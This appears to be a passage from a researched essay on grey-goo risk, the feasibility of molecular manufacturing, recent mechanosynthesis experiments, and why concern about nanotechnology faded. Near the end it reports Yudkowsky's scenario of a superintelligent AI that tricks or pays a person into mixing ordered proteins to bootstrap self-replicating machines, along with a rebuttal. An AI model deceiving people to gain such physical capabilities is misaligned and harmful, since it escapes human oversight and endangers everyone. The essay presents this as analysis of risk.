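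The heat limit would not slow the replicators at first. In the 27°C case, they could keep doubling every 100 seconds until they weighed about 50 million tons, or 0.001% of the living world. After that, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before, because twice as many machines would be sharing the same heat allowance. The last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

Even on Freitas's assumptions, 20 months looks too long. It implies about 5 × 10²³ joules of waste heat, but he calculated elsewhere in the paper that burning every living thing would release only about 10²³ joules. Solar power could not make up the difference, because the model already includes all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. With the smaller total, replicators could consume all life in about four months at the same 4 degrees of warming.

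### How much warning?

Replies appeared within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney 2000), the programmer Hal Finney thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a vague debate but disputed his conclusion. The 20-month case assumes that replicators stay below the detectable temperature until they have eaten everything. Finney thought this absurd, because people would notice the missing forests and cities even if the temperature stayed steady. Growing slowly to avoid detection would be useful only until there were too many replicators to stop.

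He also questioned the figure of 100 megajoules. A designer trying to hide the machines would work hard to reduce their waste heat, and plants already use only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would fall to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, but Freitas had already written that nobody had a design that came close, and that machines able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be wasteful.

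Finney made a more damaging calculation the next day, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. He supposed that an attacker had spread the seeds as dust over many months, giving billions or even trillions of starting points. No single spot would look unusually hot, so the first sign would be a rise in the average temperature. He kept Freitas's copying time and energy use, and compared two levels of heat output:

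- At the detectable rise of 4 degrees, the machines produce about 5 × 10¹⁵ watts.
- At the boiling point of water, they produce about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 70 times as much.

A population that doubles every 100 seconds grows 70-fold in six or seven doublings, so the machines would go from barely detectable to lethal in about eleven minutes. The rest of the conversion would take weeks, but everything alive would already have died. Finney rounded his figures, and a more exact calculation from Freitas's formula gives between five and six doublings, or about nine minutes.

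Both calculations assume that the temperature rises as soon as the machines produce more heat. Real forests would take time to warm up, which would delay both detection and death. Freitas estimates that warming all living matter by one degree takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ joules. Warming it by 90 degrees takes 22 times as much heat as warming it by 4, but a population doubling every 100 seconds would produce the extra heat in four or five doublings, so the warning time would still be a matter of minutes.

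Robert Bradbury (2000), who had prepared the web version of Freitas's paper, defended its conclusion for accidents. He argued that an accidental release would start at one point, where satellites passing every few hours to every few days would see it in time. At the wind speed Freitas used, escaped machines could travel about 100 kilometres in three hours, so a whole region might be lost before anyone acted, but the rest of the world would have weeks to respond. Eugene Leitl (2000) objected that hot spots might be out of sight and that the machines would begin by hiding and spreading. Bradbury wrote in another message that the disagreement depended on whether the machines had evolved naturally or somebody had designed them to evade detection.

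One of Freitas's own scenarios leaves little time to respond even when the growth starts from a single machine. He considered replicators that float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Each would be about half a micrometre across, would consist mostly of shielding against ultraviolet light, and would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Not counting the time they need to spread, they would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after 2.0 days, about three and a half hours later. Freitas noted that sensitive dust monitors might detect them much earlier. As a defence, he proposed a fleet of tiny robots carrying nets that would sweep the atmosphere in about 24 hours.

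### Killing without eating

Peter McCluskey (2000), writing on a different mailing list, also challenged the heat limit. He argued that replicators could destroy the living world without converting all of it. They might turn 10% of the local living matter into more replicators, cut up the other 90% and store it for later. This would still kill the plants and animals, and the destruction could spread about ten times faster than Freitas's heat limit allows. McCluskey saw no reason to think that even this was the most dangerous strategy. He suggested basing the calculation on the least energy needed to kill, including the energy to build the machines.

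Freitas had made a similar calculation for one human body. In a scenario he called "Build/Destroy", machines multiply quietly until there are enough of them, then stop copying and attack. By his formula, 42 grams of machines drilling through a person's tissue could kill within a second, and about 0.7 grams could kill in an hour. Both amounts are a tiny fraction of a 70-kilogram body, so the danger depends little on the heat given off in converting a whole body.

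McCluskey suggested other ways around the limit. Replicators could carry heat away from the edge of a colony to places where they had already eaten everything, or do the first stages of digestion while it was still cool. He had not worked out how much these would help.

He and Finney also agreed that Freitas had confused detection with defence. People noticed AIDS, wildfires and military invasions early and still suffered great harm from them. Freitas had argued that defenders would have the advantage because they could prepare many machines beforehand and because destroying a machine usually takes less effort than building one. His most thorough defence used about 10²¹ monitoring robots, which would enter each plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. Finney replied that Freitas had set one of the most sophisticated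 uses of nanotechnology imaginable against attackers less energy-efficient than plants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, agreed with Finney.

Joy also objected that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to use it (quoted in Freitas, 2006, *Molecular Manufacturing*). Its operators would need to be very trustworthy, because the shield would be able to enter every cell and destroy what it found there.

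Given these replies, Freitas's reassurance still holds for a slow escape from one laboratory, provided that somebody is watching and has a defence ready, but it fails against an attacker who spreads the machines first. Freitas's figure of two hours and Finney's of eleven minutes both assume a machine that can consume almost anything and copy itself about ten times as fast as the fastest bacteria, and nobody had a complete design for such a machine.

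### Why a factory would not escape

Freitas had said in 2000 that such a machine was highly unlikely to arise by accident. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the policy problems of molecular manufacturing, later listed what it would need. In the passage that Freitas quotes, the machine must have five capabilities in one small package:

- mobility, to travel through the environment
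- a thin shell that keeps out ultraviolet light and unwanted chemicals
- a complete set of blueprints, with computers to interpret them
- a metabolism that breaks down whatever it finds into simple ingredients
- the means to build new machines from those ingredients

A nanofactory's tiny working parts need only the last of these. In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler argued that a nanofactory would also be a better way to make things. It would use simple robot arms, fixed in place and under shared control, instead of billions of free-floating robots that each carry their own computer and instructions. It could still make the parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially. But growth would continue only as long as people supplied each new factory with power and purified chemicals.

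The Institute of Physics, which published the paper, explained the difference in its press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*. An arm removed from the factory would be as inert as an unscrewed light bulb, and the factory itself would be no more mobile than a desktop printer. Even the early machines used to develop the factory would be unable to work by themselves. A runaway replicator would therefore require a separate, difficult engineering project that no manufacturer would have a commercial reason to start.

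This is a strong argument against the original fear that a simple laboratory accident might produce grey goo, because an engineering mistake would not give a factory the ability to move around and feed itself. But the argument depends on people choosing the factory design. Freitas thought that experiments meant to create artificial life, perhaps by letting designs evolve, might produce dangerous replicators. So in 2000 he called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, while allowing computer simulations to continue. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine.

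For anyone who did build replicators, the Foresight Institute had drawn up safety guidelines in 1999 and 2000, loosely modelled on the rules for genetic engineering. The design safeguards that Freitas and Merkle list include these:

- The machine depends on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- It receives its instructions by broadcast and cannot copy itself without them.
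- It stores any blueprint in encrypted form, so that a copying error scrambles the whole blueprint instead of producing a slightly different machine.
- Its control signals run through the entire device, so that a broken-off part cannot work alone.
- It stops working on a set date.
- It leaves a record of each copy, so that people can trace where a machine came from.

Encrypting a replicator's blueprint guards against evolution, which might make an initially harmless replicator dangerous. Natural selection needs small changes that leave an organism alive, but a change to an encrypted blueprint would scramble it so that it built nothing. A machine that also depends on an artificial vitamin would fail outside the laboratory. These safeguards could make an accident very unlikely, but someone who wants a weapon can leave them out.

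### Misuse, weapons and arms races

Drexler drew the same distinction between accident and intent. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and regretted giving it such a catchy name. He wrote that the chief danger was "what people choose to do with powerful new technologies" in a world of economic and strategic competition.

Someone might still release a self-replicating machine without a commercial motive. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought grey goo had almost no military value and limited value to terrorists, but could be used for blackmail, since cleaning up even one outbreak would be expensive. It also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, because people write and release computer viruses for no profit, and some might find it just as hard to resist releasing a replicator. Bostrom was more worried about malice. He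 thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a global defence against it, so the world would be vulnerable for some time.

Most safeguards against accidents do little to stop a factory from making weapons. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed relatively large, self-contained factories under central control. Such controls could keep ordinary users from making weapons, but the government or company in charge could still do so. Phoenix considered weapons production a far more serious problem than runaway replication, because a convenient factory could produce powerful weapons "in unprecedented quantity" without any of them copying itself.

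Rival states would then have reasons to fear each other. Bostrom reported an argument that molecular manufacturing would be less stable than nuclear weapons because each side would have a strong incentive to keep adding to its arsenal and, in a crisis, to strike first. The doubling time in *Nanosystems* helps explain the worry. If the number of factories could double every 10,000 seconds, a country that started one day before its rival would have about 400 times as many, as long as its materials lasted, so the rival might attack before the gap grew that large.

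An arms race could also bring back the risk of accidents that careful engineers had ruled out. Bostrom compared nanotechnology with nuclear power. People could have used nuclear power only in reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet, but states also built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert, creating a risk of accidental war. Armies might likewise build risky replicators that no manufacturer would want. Freitas therefore favoured a narrow ban on dangerous designs over a ban on the whole technology. He expected a total ban to fail and to hold back the people working on defences.

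## Can molecular manufacturing be built, and how far has it come?

Escaped replicators and nanofactories that mass-produce weapons both depend on machines that can repeatedly put chosen atoms in chosen places with few mistakes. In September 2001 the American chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that such machines were impossible. His opinion carried weight because he had shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a cage of 60 carbon atoms, and was a leading spokesman for the US nanotechnology programme.

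### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley first argued that a single molecular robot would be too slow. Even at a billion bonds a second, it would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of a product. The proposal therefore depended on robots that could do all the chemistry needed to build copies of themselves.

Smalley wrote, in a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He gave two reasons why no robot could do it. When two atoms bond, perhaps a dozen others nearby also shift, all within a space about a nanometre across. Smalley thought a robot would need to hold every one of them, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. He also thought the fingers would be sticky, because their atoms would bond to whatever they carried and often fail to release it in the right place.

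In an open letter of April 2003, Drexler replied that assemblers had no such fingers. He cited enzymes and ribosomes, which do precise chemistry without gripping each atom. An enzyme holds a molecule in a pocket of the right shape, and the forces between atoms cause it to react.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the next exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked what it could make. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, he argued, so they can't build anything that water would destroy. No living thing makes steel, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. He also asked where a self-replicating robot would get its enzymes.

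Drexler answered that his mature machines would use mechanical arms and conveyors instead of enzymes and water. Smalley said this would fail too. In a reaction, many atoms move at once along a particular path, and he did not believe that an arm pushing in a few directions could guide them all.

Smalley's original objection would also rule out enzymes, since it required a separate finger for every atom near a reaction. His claim that enzymes need water was too broad, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes keep working in organic solvents. But his last point was good, since enzymes and ribosomes gave little evidence about reactions between rigid parts in a vacuum.

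Some direct evidence did exist. In the same year, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope against cold silicon and removed a chosen atom by mechanical force alone. They also put a single atom into a gap in the surface. These experiments changed strong chemical bonds under mechanical control, though they were still far from assembling a machine.

### Two official reviews and two physicists

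In their 2004 report on nanotechnology, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering said they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. These findings gave regulators good reason to attend to other things first, but they were weaker evidence about what people could eventually build, because hardly anyone had tried.

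A US National Research Council committee was more cautious in *A Matter of Size* (2006), saying neither that molecular manufacturing would work nor that it was impossible. It doubted the predicted speeds and error rates, and thought nobody could yet tell which line of research might lead to systems that greatly outperformed living cells. It recommended funding research that linked the theoretical models to experimental demonstrations.

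Richard Jones, a British physicist and author of *Soft Machines* (2004), had more specific doubts. He argued that a cell's machines are floppy and make use of the constant jostling of the molecules around them, whereas Drexler's designs shrank ordinary mechanical engineering to a scale where that jostling is a nuisance. In 2005 Jones listed problems he wanted advocates to solve. The surfaces of tiny diamond parts might rearrange themselves. Heat might make closely fitting parts jam, and friction might be much worse than Drexler had calculated. A factory would also have to let in raw materials while keeping out every stray molecule that could react with its machinery.

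Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who used microscopes to move atoms, pressed Chris Phoenix for a sequence of reactions that somebody could try. One of his main concerns was the microscope's tip. Experimenters seldom know how the last few atoms of a tip are arranged, and touching a surface can change them, so they seldom know exactly what is reacting with the surface.

In 2008 Moriarty won a British grant to test proposals by Freitas and Merkle for building diamond with such tips. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by mechanical force, but did not build diamond. In a 2012 paper subtitled "Probing the probe", he and his colleagues examined how the tip affected their silicon images.

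### A microscope with its tip on the sample

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage. A small current crosses the gap and falls steeply as the gap widens, so a computer can map the bumps in the surface as the tip passes over them. In 1989, scientists at IBM used such a microscope to drag xenon atoms across nickel. Xenon barely sticks to nickel, so they were sliding loosely held atoms around rather than joining parts together.

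CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has found a way around the unknown tip. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund its work, and Freitas and Merkle are among its researchers. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), written by sixty authors at the company, describes a microscope in which the blunt probe is the workpiece and the sharp tips are molecules standing on the sample.

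The probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to 1,200°C cleans it and leaves a flat terrace of crystal at the top, tens of nanometres across. The researchers scatter tall molecules thinly over a second piece of silicon and scan the probe above them. Each upright molecule produces an image of the terrace overhead. The researchers can therefore see the atoms they are about to work on, and they know the structure of the molecule they will use as the tool.

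Taleana Huff and colleagues had presented these molecules in an earlier company paper, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). Each has a rigid cage for a body and three legs that bond to the silicon. Two carbon atoms capped with iodine sit at the top. Removing the iodine with a voltage exposes a carbon atom that readily forms a new bond.

For their first test, Barrera and colleagues covered the probe's terrace with hydrogen and tried to remove one chosen atom. They lined up an uncapped molecule, set the voltage to zero and brought the two sides together. If the next image showed no change, they tried again 50 picometres deeper, which is less than half the length of a carbon bond. In 27 of 28 trials at 4.4 kelvins, the molecule removed a single hydrogen atom.

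### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

Removing atoms is the easier half of building. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecules to add carbon. They worked at 4 kelvins, in this order:

1. Pulses of voltage remove two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a trough in the silicon, leaving two silicon atoms ready to bond.
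2. A higher voltage strips the iodine from a nearby molecule, well away from the building site.
3. The operators line up the molecule with the middle of the trough and set the voltage to zero.
4. They bring the two sides together and pull them apart, a little deeper each time, until the image changes.
5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

When the two sides meet, the exposed carbon bonds to one of the silicon atoms, so the pair of carbon atoms is attached to both sides. When the researchers pull the sides apart, the bond to the old molecule usually breaks first, and the carbon pair then tips over and bridges the trough. The researchers repeated the process to make an X from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

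They also added a second pair of carbon atoms to one already in place, making a chain of four. To test how reliably they could build in stages, they made two of these chains side by side and tallied the outcomes of every attempt at each stage.

| Stage | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
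| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

The chance that all four stages will work in succession is about 70%, the product of their yields. Nine of the 24 failures happened because the molecule took a hydrogen atom from the surface instead of leaving its carbon there. The finished structures remained unchanged under the microscope for days, and some single pairs for weeks.

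These results answer much of Smalley's argument, at least for this reaction. One molecule moving straight up and down was enough, because the silicon crystal held the other atoms in place. The molecule also released its carbon in most trials. That would have been hard to predict from bond strengths alone, since the team calculated that the carbon's bond to the molecule was slightly stronger than its bond to the silicon (5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts). A simulation of the whole movement did reproduce the result.

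Smalley was right that the surroundings matter. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating that limits where carbon can attach. The molecule left its carbon on the surface in only 107 of 197 trials (54%), and the carbon settled in several arrangements. In the other trials, it often pulled out a silicon atom. The team could rarely make a planned structure that needed more than about five steps.

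Blue and colleagues then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon, replacing the germanium atom in its cage with carbon and shortening its legs. The new molecule succeeded in all 63 trials at 4 kelvins and all 100 at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team calls this "perfect selectivity", although a hundred successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of three or four per cent. They used the molecule to cut an L shape by removing about ten silicon atoms. In another trial, they used it to clear away a silicon atom that had come loose by mistake, a kind of repair that a working factory would need.

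The evidence for what the team built is good but indirect. The researchers identified each product by comparing its image with a simulated one and by noting how the image changed when a molecule lost or gained atoms. One detail in the simulated image of the four-carbon chain did not appear in the real one, which they attribute to limited resolution. All the measurements come from a company that holds patents on the method and has not released the data behind *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*.

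### The distance to a factory

The speed of these experiments is harder to establish than their accuracy. Cowie and colleagues report no time per placement, but they had to take a new image after every approach. For comparison, an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States pushes molecules across a surface at roughly a minute per attempt, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

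| | *Nanosystems* | Experiments by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations by one device | More than a million a second | About one a minute at Oak Ridge |
| Size of product | One kilogram, or about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms | 18 carbon atoms |
| Temperature | Room temperature | 4 kelvins for adding carbon, 77 for removing silicon |
| Material | Stiff, diamond-like solids | Chains of two or four carbon atoms on silicon |
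| Time to double the machinery | Under 10,000 seconds | No self-replication |

The speeds differ by a factor of about 60 million. If the Ottawa team could place one carbon pair a minute without a break, it would need about 950 years to place the billion atoms Drexler allowed for a replicator. A factory would make up for this by running enormous numbers of devices at once, but so far one microscope works with one molecule at a time.

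Errors are just as serious. At 97% per step, the best yield so far, a run of a thousand placements would be error-free less than once in a trillion tries. The failure rate would have to fall below about one in 1.4 million for a part made of a million separately placed pieces to have a better than even chance of being correct. Checking and repairing each step would allow a higher failure rate, but would also take time.

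The cold helps reduce errors. By the formula Drexler used for thermal motion, a part at 4 kelvins moves about a ninth as far as it would at room temperature, and at 77 kelvins about half as far. Cooling also stops loose atoms from wandering over the surface. The experiments therefore avoid several of the problems on Jones's list, but they don't show how a warm machine full of moving parts would deal with them.

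The range of materials is also narrow. The researchers can remove hydrogen and silicon, and they can add pairs of carbon atoms to a flat silicon crystal. They have not made diamond, metal, or any moving part. Their tools are molecules that chemists made in flasks by ordinary synthesis, and each can deliver one pair of carbon atoms before the operators have to find another. A self-replicating system would have to make and reload its own tools, as well as build the arm, the controls and the rest of the machinery. Nobody has made any part of such a system by mechanosynthesis.

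The strongest version of the case against Drexler, that controlled mechanical chemistry can't work, has turned out to be wrong. But Drexler claimed much greater capabilities than that, and most of them have been calculated but not demonstrated.

### AI at the microscope

AI could help by working out designs that need fewer experiments or by running experiments faster, as the Oak Ridge system does. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, used that system to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper at 9.7 kelvins. One program finds the molecules in the microscope's image, another assigns each molecule to a target position, and a third chooses the voltage, current and tip speed for dragging it there.

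The third program used reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries actions and adjusts its choices according to a score. It earned 5 points for moving a molecule halfway to its target and 100 for getting it there. Because each attempt on the microscope was slow, the researchers first trained the program on a stored set of earlier attempts and then let it improve during construction.

The system arranged 37 molecules into a pattern that made electrons in the copper surface behave somewhat as they do in graphene, a single sheet of carbon. This took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, or about 40 minutes per molecule. The announcement AZoNano carried describes 25 hours of work "without a human operator", but later explains that people still had to step in when the tip became unstable. Narasimha and colleagues call their system "semi-automated".

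This usefully automates an older technique, but it is much easier than mechanosynthesis. The molecules slide over the copper without forming new bonds to one another. In one test the program counted a molecule as delivered if it came within 0.3 nanometres of the target, more than twice the distance between the two carbon atoms in the Ottawa experiments.

AI agents have since taken over some of the tip repairs. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) connected general-purpose language models to a microscope at Boston College. A human expert first taught the models how to reshape a damaged tip by touching it to the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then restored a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes without further help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 restored another tip in 116 minutes,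 after the researchers told it that the motor moving the sample was jammed. A smaller model failed to complete the repair.

The agents had more trouble with faults that the instrument did not report. When the motor first jammed, nobody told the agent, and it guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal. A later set of commands for 6,000 steps moved the tip by only 6.5 nanometres. In another run, the researchers fitted a bent tip without saying so. The agent noticed that something was wrong but never worked out what, and the human expert who took over couldn't get a good image either.

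In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an agent twice applied a pulse of 5 volts for a thousandth of a second. The first pulse damaged the tip and the second sharpened it. Neither the agent nor a person could see the arrangement of atoms that made the difference, so the only way to learn the outcome was to scan again. The silicon probes in Ottawa reduce this uncertainty, since heating restores them to a known state. Combining these probes with capable agents looks like an obvious next step and could speed up the work considerably.

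### Could a superintelligence skip most of the experiments?

Progress has been much faster on Drexler's original route, which began with proteins. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed a protein of 93 amino acids that folded into a shape not known in nature. AI has since made such design far easier. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding to all five intended targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

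Drexler was therefore right in 1986 that designers could get around the difficulty of predicting how natural proteins fold. But a protein that sticks to a target cannot follow instructions as a programmable arm would, and the new design methods have not yet produced the next stage of his plan, which was to use proteins to build tougher machines.

Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence could get through the remaining stages very quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he imagined an AI that works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to companies that make molecules to order. It then pays somebody to mix the vials that arrive, or tricks them into doing it. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude device that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and the AI uses it to build better ones. He thought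 this might take about a week. In 2022 he described the possible product as "diamondoid bacteria", which would run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from elements in the air, much like the floating replicators that Freitas had considered.

In a 2023 reply, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?*, a physicist who writes as titotal found that experimental work on building diamond mechanically had almost stopped and had never come close to a working machine. Titotal argued that intelligence alone would not be enough to produce one, because chemistry has to be tested. Exact quantum calculations become too large to carry out as the number of electrons grows, so chemists use approximations and need experiments to learn where those go wrong.

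The Ottawa results weaken the first part of this rebuttal, since the research has not reached a dead end, but they give some support to the second. The team could not reliably predict from calculated bond strengths which bond would break, and on bare silicon the same movement of the same molecule gave different products. They needed hundreds of trials to measure how often each step worked. However, they were using 2020s software, and a superintelligence might have much better approximations.

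Yudkowsky can also use Drexler's argument about proteins, that a designer needs only one workable design made from predictable parts. Nobody knows whether such a design exists for each stage between a vial of proteins and a diamond-building machine. A superintelligence might find these designs, or it might discover that some stages require long series of measurements that it would have to wait for instruments to make.

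The week in Yudkowsky's scenario leaves very little time for such measurements. He cited suppliers that could deliver within 72 hours, so the AI could order molecules about twice. Its first device would have to work almost immediately, but would be far more complicated than the binding proteins of 2026. About eight in nine of those proteins failed. An AI that had months or years, and many automated laboratories working in parallel, would need much less confidence in untested designs.

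## When and why did concern about nanotechnology fade?

Concern about nanotechnology faded at different times in two groups, and an explanation that fits one may not fit the other. American scientists and officials pushed self-replicating machines out of policy discussions between 2003 and 2005. People who studied threats to human survival still rated nanotechnology as dangerous as AI in 2008, and turned away from it over the following decade.

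### The rankings from 2002 to 2022

Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden disasters had put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top, above badly programmed superintelligence. In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the medians, including these:

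| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants gave nanotechnology weapons and AI the same chance of causing extinction, the highest of any risk. They thought a nanotechnology accident was only a tenth as likely as the weapons to cause extinction. They also thought the weapons were much more likely than AI to kill a million people. Their median estimate for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so they apparently expected an AI disaster that large to leave no survivors.

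These numbers are better evidence of what the participants feared than of the size of the risks. They come from an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, and the answers varied widely. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, but some people may have meant a blank as a zero, and counting those zeros would have lowered the medians. They also warned that people overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and advised taking the results "with a grain of salt".

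Open Philanthropy was much less worried in 2015. It concluded that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) "does not yet pose a significant risk", though the people it interviewed generally found some form of it plausible in principle. They also thought a sudden advance was very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government was working in secret. Hostility to Drexler is unlikely to explain the low priority, because Nick Beckstead, who prepared the review, had worked with him at Oxford and drew heavily on his views.

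In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. Unlike the 2008 estimates, his didn't list nanotechnology separately but included it among "other" man-made risks, which he put at 1 in 50 altogether. The two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Ord's are one person's and also cover a permanent collapse that leaves people alive. He meant them only to show the right order of magnitude.

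Two years later, in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2022) rated the subject "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. It thought AI and nuclear weapons were more likely to threaten human survival, and saw more concrete ways to reduce the risk from pandemics. Its figures came from Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, who guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 20–70% chance of being possible and a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040. He called the second guess unstable. He also estimated that the equivalent of about one person was working full time on strategy for advanced nanotechnology.

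### Billions for a word

J. Storrs Hall, who co-founded a company that made software for designing molecular machines, blames public funding for the failure of Drexler's programme. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) summarises the argument of his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* Once the US government began funding nanotechnology, people who made fine powders and carbon nanotubes rushed to call their work nanotechnology. Hall calls this the Machiavelli Effect. He also holds that established materials scientists attacked the reputation of Drexler's version to win the grants.

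President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in a January 2000 speech at Caltech, in which he borrowed Feynman's question about what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. His budget proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million in a year, according to Lane and Kalil (2005), two of the Initiative's architects.

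The reasons for the programme mainly concerned research funding and had little to do with assemblers. Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, reconstructed its history from interviews, newspapers, congressional hearings and the Foresight Institute's newsletters. A science lobbyist told them that Congress was doubling the medical research budget while spending on physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get politicians excited about those subjects. A physicist told them that researchers seeking the money had hyped the field "way beyond Drexler".

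The promise of controlling single atoms helped win funding for research that mostly did not attempt it. An early planning document described the essence of nanotechnology as working "atom by atom" to create large structures. The Initiative then defined nanotechnology by size, which included powders and coatings. Works in Progress suggests the definition may have changed because officials feared the association with grey goo, or simply because researchers wanted grants.

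By 2015 the Initiative had far more money than work on APM did. According to Open Philanthropy, that year's federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the Initiative, whereas the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013. Its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, took in $2,194. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix estimated that all spending on APM was around $1 million a year, assuming there were no secret projects. The physicist Richard Jones thought that about $150 million over ten years, or about 1% of the Initiative's budget each year, would make the field grow significantly.

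Hall is right that the word attracted billions of dollars and that Drexler's proposal got almost none of it. But scientists had started using the word in a wider sense long before the Initiative created a large American fund to compete for. In October 1987, a year after *Engines of Creation* appeared, Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology and defined it as manufacture and measurement at 0.1 to 100 nanometres. By 1990 the Foresight Institute was complaining about this "broader, British meaning".

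Drexler's allies also helped to widen the field. Stine Grodal, who studied five groups involved in nanotechnology up to 2005, found that futurists and government officials at first expanded its boundaries to attract money and public support. The money then drew in entrepreneurs, service firms and scientists, who broadened the definition further. The futurists and officials tried to narrow the field again only when these newcomers threatened their identity and access to resources.

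Jones is sceptical of the story that chemists hijacked the Initiative. In Soft Machines' *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, he says the story is popular with Drexler's followers and holds that Feynman laid out a vision and Drexler named it. He cites Chris Toumey, who studied the influence of Feynman's lecture and found that people gave it this importance only in retrospect. Many of the chemists and physicists who received grants were continuing work they had begun for other reasons.

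### The study that Congress dropped

The best support for Hall's account is a change in the wording of a law. In April 2003 Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's co-founder and president, asked Congress to have technical experts study what nanotechnology could do, according to the House Science Committee's summary of the hearing. The original House bill included a study of molecular manufacturing. The final Act, dated 3 December 2003, instead required the National Research Council to study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", according to the U.S. Code.

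Self-assembly means that molecules come together by themselves, as the parts of a virus do in a test tube. Nobody doubted that this worked, and the industry newsletter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* (2003) compared the study to testing whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Its writers at first assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers. After hearing from people close to the bill, they concluded that somebody had chosen the words to exclude Drexler's proposal.

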